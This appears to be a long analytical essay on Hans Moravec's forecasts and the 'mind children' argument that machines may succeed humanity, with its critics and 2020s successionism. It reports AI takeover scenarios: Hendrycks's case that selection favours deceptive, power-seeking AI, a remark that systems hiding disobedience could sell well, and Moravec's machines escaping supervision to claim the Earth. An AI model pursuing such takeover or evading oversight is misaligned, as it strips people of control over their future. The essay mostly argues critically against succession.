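
| Forecast | Type | Predicted date | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | Ability | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence | Ability | "Within our lifetime" | Had not happened when he died in 2016 |
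| Good, 1962: machines that design their successors and set off an explosion in science | Ability | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | Ability | By 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI substantially solved | Ability | Within a generation | Missed |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence | Ability | 1973–1978 | Missed, though he denied having said it |
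| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | Ability | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1976–78: brain-scale computing for $1 million | Hardware | About 1988 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Moravec, 1976–78: machines that think as well as people | Ability | About 1988 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1978: "truly smart machines" | Ability | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988: 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million | Hardware | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
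| Moravec, 1988: the same for $1,000 | Hardware | 2030 | Met by about 2020, if graphics processors count |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | Ability | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Moravec, 1998: 100 trillion operations a second in a home computer | Hardware | Before 2030 | Roughly met by the most powerful graphics cards |
| Moravec, 1999: lizard-like robots for simple household chores | Ability | 2010 | Missed, apart from specialised machines such as robot vacuum cleaners |
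| Moravec, 1999: a mobile robot with human intellectual abilities | Ability | 2040 | Still open |

Good kept moving his predicted date later as the earlier ones approached. Moravec's hardware forecasts from 1988 onwards were much more accurate. In 2004, according to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. In 2020, Sony and Microsoft were selling games consoles for about $500 with graphics processors rated at slightly more than 10 trillion operations a second. This comparison overstates the consoles' general computing power, because graphics processors are best at doing many similar calculations at once, but even a large correction would put the forecast only a few years out.

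The Virginia Tech machine had the computing power that a mind required according to *Mind Children*, but nobody had a program that could turn the machine into one. Moravec treated the software problem lightly in his early essays. In the 1976–78 essay, he supposed that software would keep pace because big computers help people write programs. He compared the problem to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and much easier with a strong one. Moravec recalled that his former adviser, John McCarthy, held nearly the opposite view, that existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

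Moravec also argued from evolution that the right programs would not be very hard to find. Octopuses, birds and mammals had become intelligent separately, which suggested to him that intelligence develops easily. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and about as long again to reach people. Engineers had built electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so he expected the next step in 2010. The argument is weak because he chose which events to count, and the time between evolutionary steps doesn't show how long a program will take to write.

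Moravec had a better argument by 1998. He pointed out that computers in general became far more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. He concluded that AI improves when researchers get faster computers. Later progress largely supports this, since the rapid advances of the 2010s came after researchers began using cheap graphics processors. But the same history shows that computing power equal to a brain's isn't enough by itself.

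Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, raised a more basic doubt about whether the mind is a kind of machine. He complained that Moravec took this for granted, and pointed out that most of the book's projections would fail if it wasn't true. In 1999 Moravec proposed a test. If he was wrong, people would eventually find particular human or animal skills that robots lacked even with enough computing power to match the whole brain.

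### Why physical skill has lagged

Most of the skills that machines still lack in 2026 are ones that animals also have. Moravec saw this difficulty early. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled the shock of the early 1970s, when reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Leithauser repeated an example from *Mind Children*, that a robot learns to play expert chess more easily than it learns to move the pieces.

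Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly without noticing, because until recently they had no competition. He later pictured human skills as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, while walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the highest peaks.

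Customers' demand for reliability made the robots' problem harder. A cleaning robot that falls downstairs needs a repairman, whereas a chess program can play again after a bad move. Moravec wrote in 1999 that only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide. Buyers wanted six months without serious trouble, and they regularly rejected machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over somebody's foot or fell downstairs.

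Moravec correctly expected physical skill to be difficult, but he was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. In 1991 he expected robots to pass through reptile, mammal and monkey stages before anyone added humanlike reasoning in the 2030s. He thought reasoning programs needed a robot's model of the world, without which a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. But programs trained mainly on text acquired enough common sense to avoid that mistake without any physical experience. By 2026 they could outdo most people at many kinds of mental work, while no robot could do ordinary household chores as reliably as a person.

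Robots' ability to do physical work matters to the competition argument because a society of machines has to make more machines. Until robots can dig mines, run factories and repair one another, all machines depend on people to exist, however well they reason.

### Genetic takeover

Moravec called the end of that dependence a *genetic takeover*, the replacement of one carrier of heredity by another. The phrase comes from A. G. Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, who used it in the title of a 1982 book on the origin of life. He suggested that the first things to evolve were crystals of clay. A growing crystal can copy the pattern of defects in its layers, so some patterns could spread more than others. If one pattern helped to form a protective coating of organic molecules, clay with that pattern would spread more and the molecules would become more common. Over time the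 molecules would become more complex, until they could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay.

This theory about chemistry is controversial, but Moravec's forecast doesn't depend on it. He borrowed its pattern, in which an old carrier supports a new one because the new one is useful to it, until the old one is no longer needed. *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1987), the conference paper in which he did this, predates *Mind Children*, but the idea had already appeared, without the name, in the 1976–78 essay.

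In Moravec's version, people inherit genes from their parents and culture from other minds, through speech, books and now computers. Culture first spread because it helped people survive. Machines then began to store it and help extend it. He says the takeover will be complete when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and DNA "will find itself out of a job".

In his talk *Memetic Takeover*, the writer Tim Tyler gives simpler examples from technology. The fountain pen is partly a modified quill, but the typewriter derives very little from pens and descends from other machines. Tyler compares people working with computers to a horse pulling a cart, a combination of animal and machine that came before the car.

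The old carrier can survive a takeover. Clay is still common, and people still use pens. Unlike clay, people can also see what is happening, an important difference that the comparison leaves out.

### A vanishing share and a growing population

Moravec wrote in 1978 that humans "will not necessarily become fewer" and that the machines would multiply faster. For example, suppose there are 1 billion people and 1 million machines, and the number of people doubles every 50 years while the number of machines doubles every 2 years.

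| Years from the start | People (millions) | Machines (millions) | People as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,149 | 32 | 97.3% |
| 20 | 1,320 | 1,024 | 56.3% |
| 30 | 1,516 | 32,768 | 4.4% |
| 40 | 1,741 | 1,048,576 | 0.17% |

After ten years people still make up 97% of the population, so the change is easy to miss at first. The numbers are equal when 1,000 × 2^(t/50) = 2^(t/2), at *t* ≈ 21 years. After 40 years people are about 0.17% of the total, although there are about 74% more of them than at the start.

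Moravec can infer extinction, or even a smaller population, from a vanishing share only if he also assumes that people and machines compete for something scarce.

Suppose that the Earth can support a total of only 2,000 million people and machines, that a machine takes up as much room as a person, and that crowding slows the growth of both equally. The shares then change as before, but 0.17% of 2,000 million is only about 3.3 million people, so people have lost their places to machines without anyone attacking them.

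Moravec's texts point both ways on this premise. In 1978 Moravec called intelligent machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche", which implies that they need what people need. But his robots live on sunlight and asteroids, and people can use neither without a great deal of equipment. By 1991 Moravec had production moving into space and leaving the Earth behind as a kind of nature preserve. Without a reason for the machines to come back for the Earth's land and energy, the competition argument gives people a tiny share of a very large civilisation. (Moravec was content with that because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring.)

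### Does selection work on machines that people choose?

Step 4 of the argument treats societies like organisms, but there are only about 200 countries, they rarely disappear, and they can copy one another's inventions without being replaced. Natural selection works best on large populations over many generations, so it should work slowly on countries. It should work better on companies, which fail often and in large numbers, and better still on machines, if machines are subject to it.

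Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can act on AI systems. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three, because developers produce many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that do well.

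Hendrycks then argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He expected successful AI systems to be selfish in the biological sense, in which a trait is selfish if it helps its carrier spread at the expense of others, whatever the carrier feels. To counter this, he proposed designing the systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

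The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*). They accepted that AI systems may satisfy a minimal definition of natural selection, but argued that the process looks more like domestication. Breeders chose dogs and cattle partly for docility, and people can likewise choose obedient AI systems. The more that intelligent planners direct the selection, the less reason there is to expect the ruthless traits that evolve in the wild. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went "feral" and began to reproduce unsupervised.

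The reply is strong where buyers can see what they are getting. Moravec's customers rejected a robot that fell downstairs, and presumably they would also have rejected one that disobeyed. But buyers can select only for what they notice, so a system that hides its disobedience may sell as well as an obedient one. Some buyers may also want bad behaviour if it is directed at others. A company that wants an honest assistant for itself may be happy with one that misleads its competitors.

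The domestication reply is a weak answer to Moravec, however, because he never claimed that the machines would be selfish. Tractors are docile, and farmers chose which ones to buy, but tractors still displaced most working horses. Selection by buyers protects the buyers at most, not workers who can offer only labour that a machine does more cheaply.

Moravec expected some corporations to have no human employees or investors, so even the buyers of machines might not always be human. Nobody in these corporations would be choosing machines for people's benefit. He thought people would still play a central part in writing the laws for these corporations. Human control would then depend on politics, because it could no longer come from customers' choices.

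### Would people still be worth employing?

An economist might object to step 5 that people can have useful work even if machines do everything better. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known version of this point in 1960, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Writers often cite Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They usually omit the next sentences, where he said people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as working in rough surroundings and serving others face to face.

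Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up to do a task. Suppose a machine can produce 100 drawings or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can produce 1 drawing or clean 5 rooms. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 drawings for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only a fifth of a drawing. If there are few machines, it makes sense to keep them drawing and pay people to clean.

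If anybody can rent another machine for $1 an hour, the situation changes. That machine cleans ten rooms, so nobody has to pay more than 10 cents for a clean room. A person who cleans five rooms an hour can earn at most 50 cents. In general:

highest hourly wage = machine's hourly cost × (person's output ÷ machine's output)

The person still has a job and both sides gain from the trade, but the wage may not cover food and housing. Simon's argument is therefore a reason to expect adequate wages only while machines are scarce, or in work where customers want a human being. Moravec described a world where machines are plentiful. He wrote in 1998 that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, and he gave $1,000 as a suitable price for their "brains".

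Low wages also wouldn't necessarily make people poor, because those who own machines, or who receive part of what the machines produce, don't need to sell their labour. Moravec later imagined the whole species retiring comfortably in this way. Whether people could rely on such an income depends on ownership and law, which the competition argument doesn't cover.

### Can governments hold back?

Moravec asked why people should not delay the machines for as long as possible. He argued that no country could safely do so. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would soon lose to the Soviet Union's armed forces or its trading partners' industries, and the ideals behind its decision would no longer matter to anyone else.

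This is a reasonable argument against a complete halt by one country, but governments have milder options. For instance, they could let machines do most work and reserve certain decisions for people, which would be somewhat slower. The delay matters more when everyone is growing faster. If one economy grows by 3% a year and another by 2.9%, the slower one is only about 9% smaller after a century. But if one society of machines doubles every 2 years and another, held back by human supervisors, doubles every 2.2 years, the slower one is little more than a quarter of the other's size after 40 years. Moravec's argument therefore gets much stronger once growth is as fast as he expected, which gives governments a reason to agree on limits before then.

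Countries have made such agreements. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not completely stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but far fewer countries have them than could have built them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol led almost every country to give up profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Limits on intelligent machines would probably be harder to agree on, because the machines would be useful in nearly every industry and a computer doing forbidden work looks much like any other. Still, these cases are evidence against the view that competition between states cannot be restrained.

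Moravec thought a worldwide halt would take an "evil and unlikely miracle". He argued for hurrying because a virus or asteroid would arrive sooner or later, but that is a reason only against stopping forever. Large asteroids hit the Earth so rarely that a fifty-year delay would add almost nothing to the danger from them. A deadly virus could come much sooner, but a government could prepare for one with vaccines and hospitals, without building machines that would replace people.

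## Machines as the children and heirs of humanity

Moravec forecast that machines would displace people, and he looked forward to it because he thought of the machines as humanity's offspring. He called them *mind children*, meaning machine successors that descend from human culture rather than from human genes. They would inherit humanity's sciences, stories and skills, and carry these on even if no people remained. According to the *filial argument*, people should therefore welcome such machines, much as parents are glad to have children who will outlive them.

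### How the machines became children

Moravec used the metaphor about ten years before *Mind Children*. In his 1976–78 essay, he called the machines "rapidly evolving progeny of our minds" and expected a descendant "of our culture, but not our genes" to inherit the universe. He developed the comparison in *Mind Children*, writing that machines still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn" but that the human race would one day find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The word "usurped" fits the metaphor poorly, since an heir has no need to usurp anything. In *After Life* (1989), he added that these descendants would design even smarter progeny of their own. Most mind children would therefore be very remote descendants of humanity, designed by machines that other machines had designed.

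Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, predicted in *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay for *Time*, that people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life" within about fifteen years. He wrote that John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, hoped the two species would live in permanent partnership. People would supply electricity and spare parts, and the computer, "Child of man's brain rather than his loins", would look after their social and economic needs. Jastrow thought the partnership would be short, because computers were improving quickly and the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years. He expected a new species to arise out of humanity, as humanity had arisen out of *Homo erectus*. Only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist", he wrote, would assume that the new species had to be flesh and blood. He thought it would more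 probably be silicon and would take about a million years to evolve.

Jastrow's appeal to the fossil record is weak. Many species have died out without leaving a successor, and no species in the record built the next one out of different materials. In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), he connected the silicon successors more closely with people. In *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, the historian Roszak (2000) quotes the passage in which a scientist moves his mind into a computer, a life Jastrow calls "the mature form of intelligent life in the universe". The New York Review of Books found the book provocative and eloquent, while Kirkus Reviews thought its union of people and machines a "very iffy prospect".

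Minsky (1994) answered the title question of his Scientific American article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace their worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, and eventually everything, turning themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and preferred Moravec's term "mind-children".

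Minsky used the word "children" for two different things. One was people who replace their brains piece by piece. If the procedure works, the result is the same person, not that person's child. The other was minds that people would build from scratch, which would think a million times faster than humans, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year. These might count as children. Even if people refused new brains for themselves, such minds could still end up running the world, and humans and machines would then be separate groups.

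The 1970 *Life* article mostly shows Minsky giving warnings, but when Darrach asked him whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm, Minsky replied, "And why not?" If Darrach quoted him accurately both times, Minsky held both attitudes at once long before 1994.

Darrach ended the article with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, who hoped that people and the "ultimate machines" could work together without conflict. If they couldn't, Quillian knew which side he would take: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." We have only Darrach's word for the quotation, but it is the period's starkest statement of willingness to side with machines over people. Quillian's reason differs from the argument that machines are humanity's children, which applies only to machines that people made. Someone loyal to intelligence itself should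 side just as readily with intelligent machines from another star.

### The case for welcoming them

Moravec makes the full argument in his 1976–78 essay. Every person dies, he reasons, and biology offers immortality only through children and culture. Culture passes on what people most value about themselves. Machines can carry that culture and will make it grow faster, which gives it a better chance of surviving asteroids and plagues. He concludes that the important part of humanity survives when machines replace people.

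Practically everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years, whether humans or machines succeed them, so mortality is no reason to prefer machines. The choice is between a future with human descendants and one without them. Mortality gives people a reason to care about their successors, but they already have human ones.

In *Superhumanism*, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, Moravec said that robots would no more mean human extinction than "a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before them. He seems to have overlooked that a new generation of children prevents extinction, since the adults die either way and only their children ensure that there are still people afterwards.

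Moravec made a better point in *Mind Children*, where he wrote that genes usually survive a death, because relatives carry them, but that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". A violinist's daughter may inherit her mother's long fingers, but not the forty years of practice. Machine heirs would prevent this loss only if somebody could copy the violinist's mind, because human pupils can also learn whatever she can put into lessons and recordings.

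People also hope to leave behind more than their culture. Many want grandchildren, and wouldn't accept a robot as a substitute, however much it knew. Moravec was entitled to rank culture above family, but he gave other people no reason to agree.

A machine would have to do more than store a culture to be its heir. Minsky put the complete works of Shakespeare at about 130 million bits, so a compact disc could hold them more than twenty times over. An heir would at least have to understand the plays, and probably care about them enough to stage them, argue about them and write new ones.

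N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar with degrees in chemistry, questioned how well a machine could understand the human culture it inherits. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) discusses *Galatea 2.2*, a novel by Richard Powers about a computer program called Helen that learns literature. Hayles points out that human language grew out of bodily experience, whereas Helen has to work backwards from the language to experiences that no program has had. A machine that has only read about hunger and cold may use the words correctly and still miss much of what they mean to people. The same is true to some extent of people who read about war without having been to one, and robots have bodies of a kind. Even so, Hayles's argument is a reason to expect machines to inherit some parts of human culture better than others, and probably mathematics better than cooking.

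### Growth as insurance against disaster

Moravec argued for hurrying on the grounds that a virus or asteroid would arrive sooner or later. In the 1976–78 essay he called holding back the growth of culture an almost certain way to commit suicide in the long term, and he gave a longer list of dangers. The sun might "go nova" (it is in fact the wrong kind of star to do so), or invaders might arrive from a culture that had not slowed its own evolution. He made much the same argument to Platt in 1995, adding changes in climate.

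Growth might help a civilisation survive by giving it better defences. Suppose a civilisation on one planet faces a 1% chance each century of a disaster that destroys it. Its chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Defences that halved the danger each century would raise this to about 61%.

Now suppose the civilisation has three settlements far apart, each with the original 1% risk, and the survivors always rebuild a lost settlement before the next century begins. The civilisation ends only if all three fail in the same century, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. It therefore has a 99.99% chance of lasting 100 centuries. Spreading out helps far more than better defences at home, and it would be much cheaper for robots than for people.

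However, this result depends on the disasters being independent. An asteroid hits one world at a time, but a war or a fault in shared software could reach all three settlements. With even a 0.1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys everything at once, the chance of lasting 100 centuries falls to about 90%. A civilisation of machines that copy one another's programs might be especially exposed to that kind of disaster. Growth can also create dangers, as it did when physics became advanced enough for nuclear weapons.

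Moravec's insurance works like life insurance, which pays the heirs after the policyholder has died. If machines replace people, the plan makes culture more likely to survive but does nothing to help people survive. Somebody who cares about people would rather have machines that look out for asteroids, help develop vaccines and build settlements where humans can live.

Moravec would have answered that a society with people in it grows more slowly, but large asteroids are too rare for slower growth to matter much. Growing as fast as possible is an advantage against only one danger on his list, an invasion from the stars, since the invaders might have grown without restraint, though nobody has found any sign of them.

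### What makes an heir

Someone can be a child without being an heir, or the reverse. The difference matters because people who call machines humanity's children promise a successor that is entitled to the future and worth leaving it to, not just one that comes later. Four imaginary machines help to show what a machine would need to be such a successor.

| Machine | Descends from people? | Shares their values? | Did people agree? | Conscious? |
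|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up among people, who gradually put it in charge | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Unknown |
| Killed its makers | Yes | Perhaps some | No | Unknown |
| Came from another star and has stored all human libraries | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Copy of one person's mind | Yes | That person's | Only that person | Disputed |

Descent from humans isn't enough to make a machine their heir, since a machine that killed its makers may have exactly the same origin as one that grew up among people. In many countries, a man who murders his father is still his son but is legally barred from inheriting from him. Shared values aren't enough either. Suppose a machine's makers loved mathematics, and it loves mathematics so much that it killed them to use their electricity for more calculations. It has carried on something they cared about, but they would still have had every reason to stop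 it.

The alien machine has all of our books but no connection with us. It largely meets the standard of Moravec's early essay, where he suggested that the loss of humanity might be bearable if the machine society took along "everything we consider important", including the information in our minds and genes. But a machine that merely stores this material resembles a museum. If it came to love the books, acted out the plays and tried to live by the best of what it read, it would be more like an adopted child. Families adopt, so a machine wouldn't have to descend from us to be our child. Moravec may have agreed, since his essay ends with minds from Earth merging with minds from elsewhere, which he thought would require only a way to translate each other's data.

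A copy of a human mind would be closer to its original than any child, and perhaps would be the same person. It would make an excellent heir to that person but a poor heir to humanity, because even a million copies of one engineer would share one native language and one set of childhood memories. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who became a fierce critic of AI, told Pörksen that every human being is a special case, the product of an individual history. He was arguing that no machine would ever be human, but his point is also a good reason not to let one person represent the species.

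The machine that grew up among people is the most convincing heir of the four, unless it has no experiences, since a machine that feels nothing would hardly be an heir. But consciousness isn't enough to make a machine an heir, because the killer might be conscious too.

Whether the machines' future would be worth having depends partly on whether they are conscious and share human values, and whether they came by it fairly depends partly on whether people consented. Descent from humanity doesn't settle either question. It does let those who build and teach a machine try to pass on their values, as parents do, though they may fail. It also makes them responsible for the result. Calling a machine a child mainly describes its origin, and the name is risky because it makes people feel they already know about its values, its consciousness and whether people consented.

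### Parents who die and people nobody asked

Parents don't normally have to die so that their children can live. Minsky's article describes an exception, a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death. Removing a certain gland lets it keep eating and live twice as long. Minsky used the octopus to explain why evolution limits life spans, and he contrasted it with humans, whose infants are so helpless that they may have needed grandparents as well as parents. By his account, human parents are still useful long after their children are born.

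Moravec replied that the machines would support people in comfort, but he also told Platt that machines in space would escape supervision, evolve rapidly and eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He thought the machines would be interested enough in their ancestors to re-create them in simulations. Few people would call children loving if they killed their father, even if they did it painlessly and kept a record of his life.

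A defender could answer that people admire parents who give up their lives for their children. But those parents choose to do so, and their children would otherwise die. Nobody has built the mind children yet, so no child would die if people decided against building them.

Most of humanity has also had no say. When Platt asked about people who don't love technological progress, Moravec answered, a little impatiently, that "they'll get used to it!" He then said more carefully that nobody would force the robots on anyone, because customers could choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, whether to upgrade it to one that learns, and later whether to have one that talks and seems to understand them.

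But people who buy a cleaning robot haven't thereby agreed to the end of the species, and neither have their neighbours who bought nothing. A long series of free purchases can lead to a result that no buyer chose. Moravec told Platt in the same conversation that progress is "inflicted on people", as natural evolution is, which is hard to reconcile with a free choice.

While preparing his article, Minsky informally polled several groups about his ideas. At least three-quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. People asked whether living 500 years wouldn't be boring and what they would do after outliving their friends, though his scientist friends could think of plenty to do with several centuries. Informal polls prove little, and these were about long life rather than replacement by machines. Still, most of the people he asked didn't want even the more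 attractive part of his future. Minsky wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous.

He did ask who should decide how many mind children there are and what they are like, but left the question open. Hayles noticed a related habit among enthusiasts of the 1990s, who wrote as if everyone were becoming posthuman, though the change affected only a small fraction of the world's population.

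Replacing humanity with machines would require far more agreement than an ordinary invention, because nobody would be left to reconsider. People who disliked printing could still have children and grandchildren who argued about what to do with it. Requiring everyone's consent would be unreasonable, since no generation has asked everyone before changing the world, but the choice should at least be made by public decision rather than through individual purchases.

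### Prejudice against machines, contempt for people

Some people who welcomed machine successors thought their critics were prejudiced. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) is a revised account of a day that John Horgan, a science journalist, spent with Minsky at MIT in 1993. Minsky told him that people would soon create machines that surpassed them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words." He also described humans as "dressed up chimpanzees". Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none, although one of Minsky's former associates had advised him to ignore any outrageous remark that Minsky didn't make three times.

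The comparison with racism fails because racists mistreat people who exist. Somebody who wants humans to keep doing science, or to keep existing, isn't mistreating a machine that nobody has built. If conscious machines did exist, they might well deserve decent treatment, but that would not entitle them to take over.

The accusation also damages the filial argument. Most people think it is fine for parents to care more about their own child than about a stranger's. If such partiality is fine, people may also be partial to human descendants. If it is a prejudice, it can't matter that the machines are *our* children, and a supporter of succession has to rely on something like Quillian's loyalty to intelligence.

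Weizenbaum made the opposite accusation, that people who look forward to machine successors have contempt for human beings. Platt reports, in paraphrase and without a source, that Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In the interview with Pörksen, which first appeared in German in 2000, Weizenbaum defended a similar comparison when Pörksen asked him the point of the analogy in his earlier statement that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity".

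Weizenbaum, who had escaped from Nazi Germany in 1936 as a Jewish boy of about thirteen, said it was no surprise that he of all people should think of the comparison. He made clear that he wasn't calling Moravec a Nazi, but he thought the two shared "the degradation of the human" and the fantasy of a perfect new man, which ends with man himself disappearing. The Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin, which made it easier to murder them. Weizenbaum thought Minsky's description of the brain as a "meat machine" was dangerous in the same way, because people don't owe respect to meat.

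Pörksen objected that such metaphors are common and mostly harmless, since people also call the heart a pump. Weizenbaum agreed that science needs them, but he was protesting the claim that a human being is *nothing more* than an information-processing machine. He also refused to argue about whether the robots were feasible. He thought them very distant at best, but believed that the picture of people as replaceable machines was already doing harm.

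Weizenbaum said that Moravec "despises the body". Some of Moravec's remarks partly support this. He described being made of protein as "a major drawback" and told Platt that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist". But these are an engineer's complaints about a design. He made them because he wanted minds to last longer and do more. He also wanted everyone to share the wealth robots produced. The comparison with Nazism fails at the most important point, since the Nazis set out to kill people and Moravec didn't want anyone to suffer.

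Weizenbaum's more modest claim, that such metaphors make the possible end of humanity seem bearable, holds up better. Moravec asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and someone who sees human history as a soap opera will presumably find its end easier to accept. But Weizenbaum didn't show that readers of *Mind Children* came to respect people less, and it would be hard to find out whether they did.

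He also suggested that the men who dreamed of robot children suffered from "uterine envy", a resentment of women's ability to give birth. Moravec told Platt that he had been obsessed with robots since childhood, long before the question of having children arose. Even if such envy did motivate these men, that would not make their arguments wrong.

Hayles, who is often grouped with Weizenbaum, made a different criticism. She wrote that her book began with "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare", Moravec's picture of a surgeon transferring a mind into a computer. She asked how such an intelligent man could suppose that a mind would stay the same without its body. She accused him of overlooking the body, which he could do without hating it. She saw this as an old Western habit of treating the body as something a person owns rather than part of what the person is. Her nightmare was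 a culture of people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories rather than the ground of being". She did not want to abolish the technology, and hoped for a version of the posthuman that accepted that human life is finite.

Hayles's objection applies most directly to mind transfer. It also applies to the filial argument where Moravec assumes that culture can leave human bodies behind and remain the same culture. Roszak, more bluntly, saw in Jastrow and others a flight from mortality, driven by the thought that machines don't die. That criticism fits Jastrow, who looked forward to "a race of immortals", better than it fits the filial argument, which starts from the premise that everyone dies. A wish to avoid death is also hardly a sign of contempt for life, since doctors work to prevent death too.

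### Succession in the 2020s

The idea has eminent supporters today. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton argued that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and not resist it, and he quoted Moravec on mind children. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward.

Sutton gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no single government or common view that could hold AI back, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He said people could choose whether to take pride in the machines as their offspring or be horrified by them as strangers.

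His four reasons condense the argument from competition. If they are right, succession will happen, but that doesn't make it good. Regarding the machines as children is then mainly a way of accepting the inevitable. Moravec had asked for more than acceptance, because he wanted people to help. And if people can choose whether the machines count as offspring, calling them offspring can't also be the reason for welcoming them.

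Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research company Emerj, uses the term *worthy successor* for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep expanding what minds can experience and do. Its origin matters much less to him, so Faggella is closer to Quillian than to Moravec, and the machine from another star might qualify.

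Faggella's test has the advantage that a machine can fail it. An unconscious machine would fail, however faithfully it preserved human culture. But nobody knows how to establish that a machine is conscious, and people disagree about what is morally valuable. The lack of consent also remains a problem, because being worthy of power doesn't give a machine the right to seize it.

Journalists began to treat these views as a movement in 2025. In June, Kylie Robison reported for *WIRED* on Faggella's symposium about the worthy successor, held in a San Francisco mansion. In October, David A. Price wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* about "Cheerful Apocalyptics", people in the AI industry who are untroubled by the thought that machines may replace humanity. The old accusation of prejudice is also still in use. In a much-repeated story, told by the physicist Max Tegmark in *Life 3.0* (2017), Google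 co-founder Larry Page defended digital life at a party and called Elon Musk "speciesist" for worrying about what it would do to humans.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit offered an explanation for the appeal of such ideas in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). People who build AI and also believe that it could end humanity are uncomfortable, and they feel better if they can believe that the ending would be good. Because they want the argument to be true, they have reason to check it with particular care, but their motive doesn't show that they are wrong, just as uterine envy would not have shown that Moravec was wrong.

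## Moving human minds into machines

People who didn't want to be replaced, even by mind children, could try to become machines through *mind transfer*, which many writers call uploading. In his 1976–78 essay, Moravec offered it to "the egomaniacs among us". He thought people were falling behind the machines because biology improves only through sex, death and many generations, while engineers can redesign a machine whenever they like. In his view, genetic engineering wouldn't close the gap because it amounts to building robots out of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures.

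### The operation

The patient lies awake with a numbed skull, next to a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program. The surgeon, which is probably a machine, opens the skull and proceeds as follows:

1. It scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface, without damaging them, and works out everything that affects how they behave.
2. It writes a program that simulates the clump and runs it on a small part of the computer.
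3. It connects fine wires to the edges of the clump, so that the simulation gets the same inputs as the neurons. Surgeon and patient check that the outputs match.
4. It inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain, and gives the patient a button. Pressing the button connects the simulation in place of the clump.
5. Once the patient is satisfied that the button makes no difference, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently and removes the clump.
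6. It repeats this with neighbouring clumps until it has dealt with the whole brain. Finally, it replaces the patient's old senses and muscles with artificial ones.

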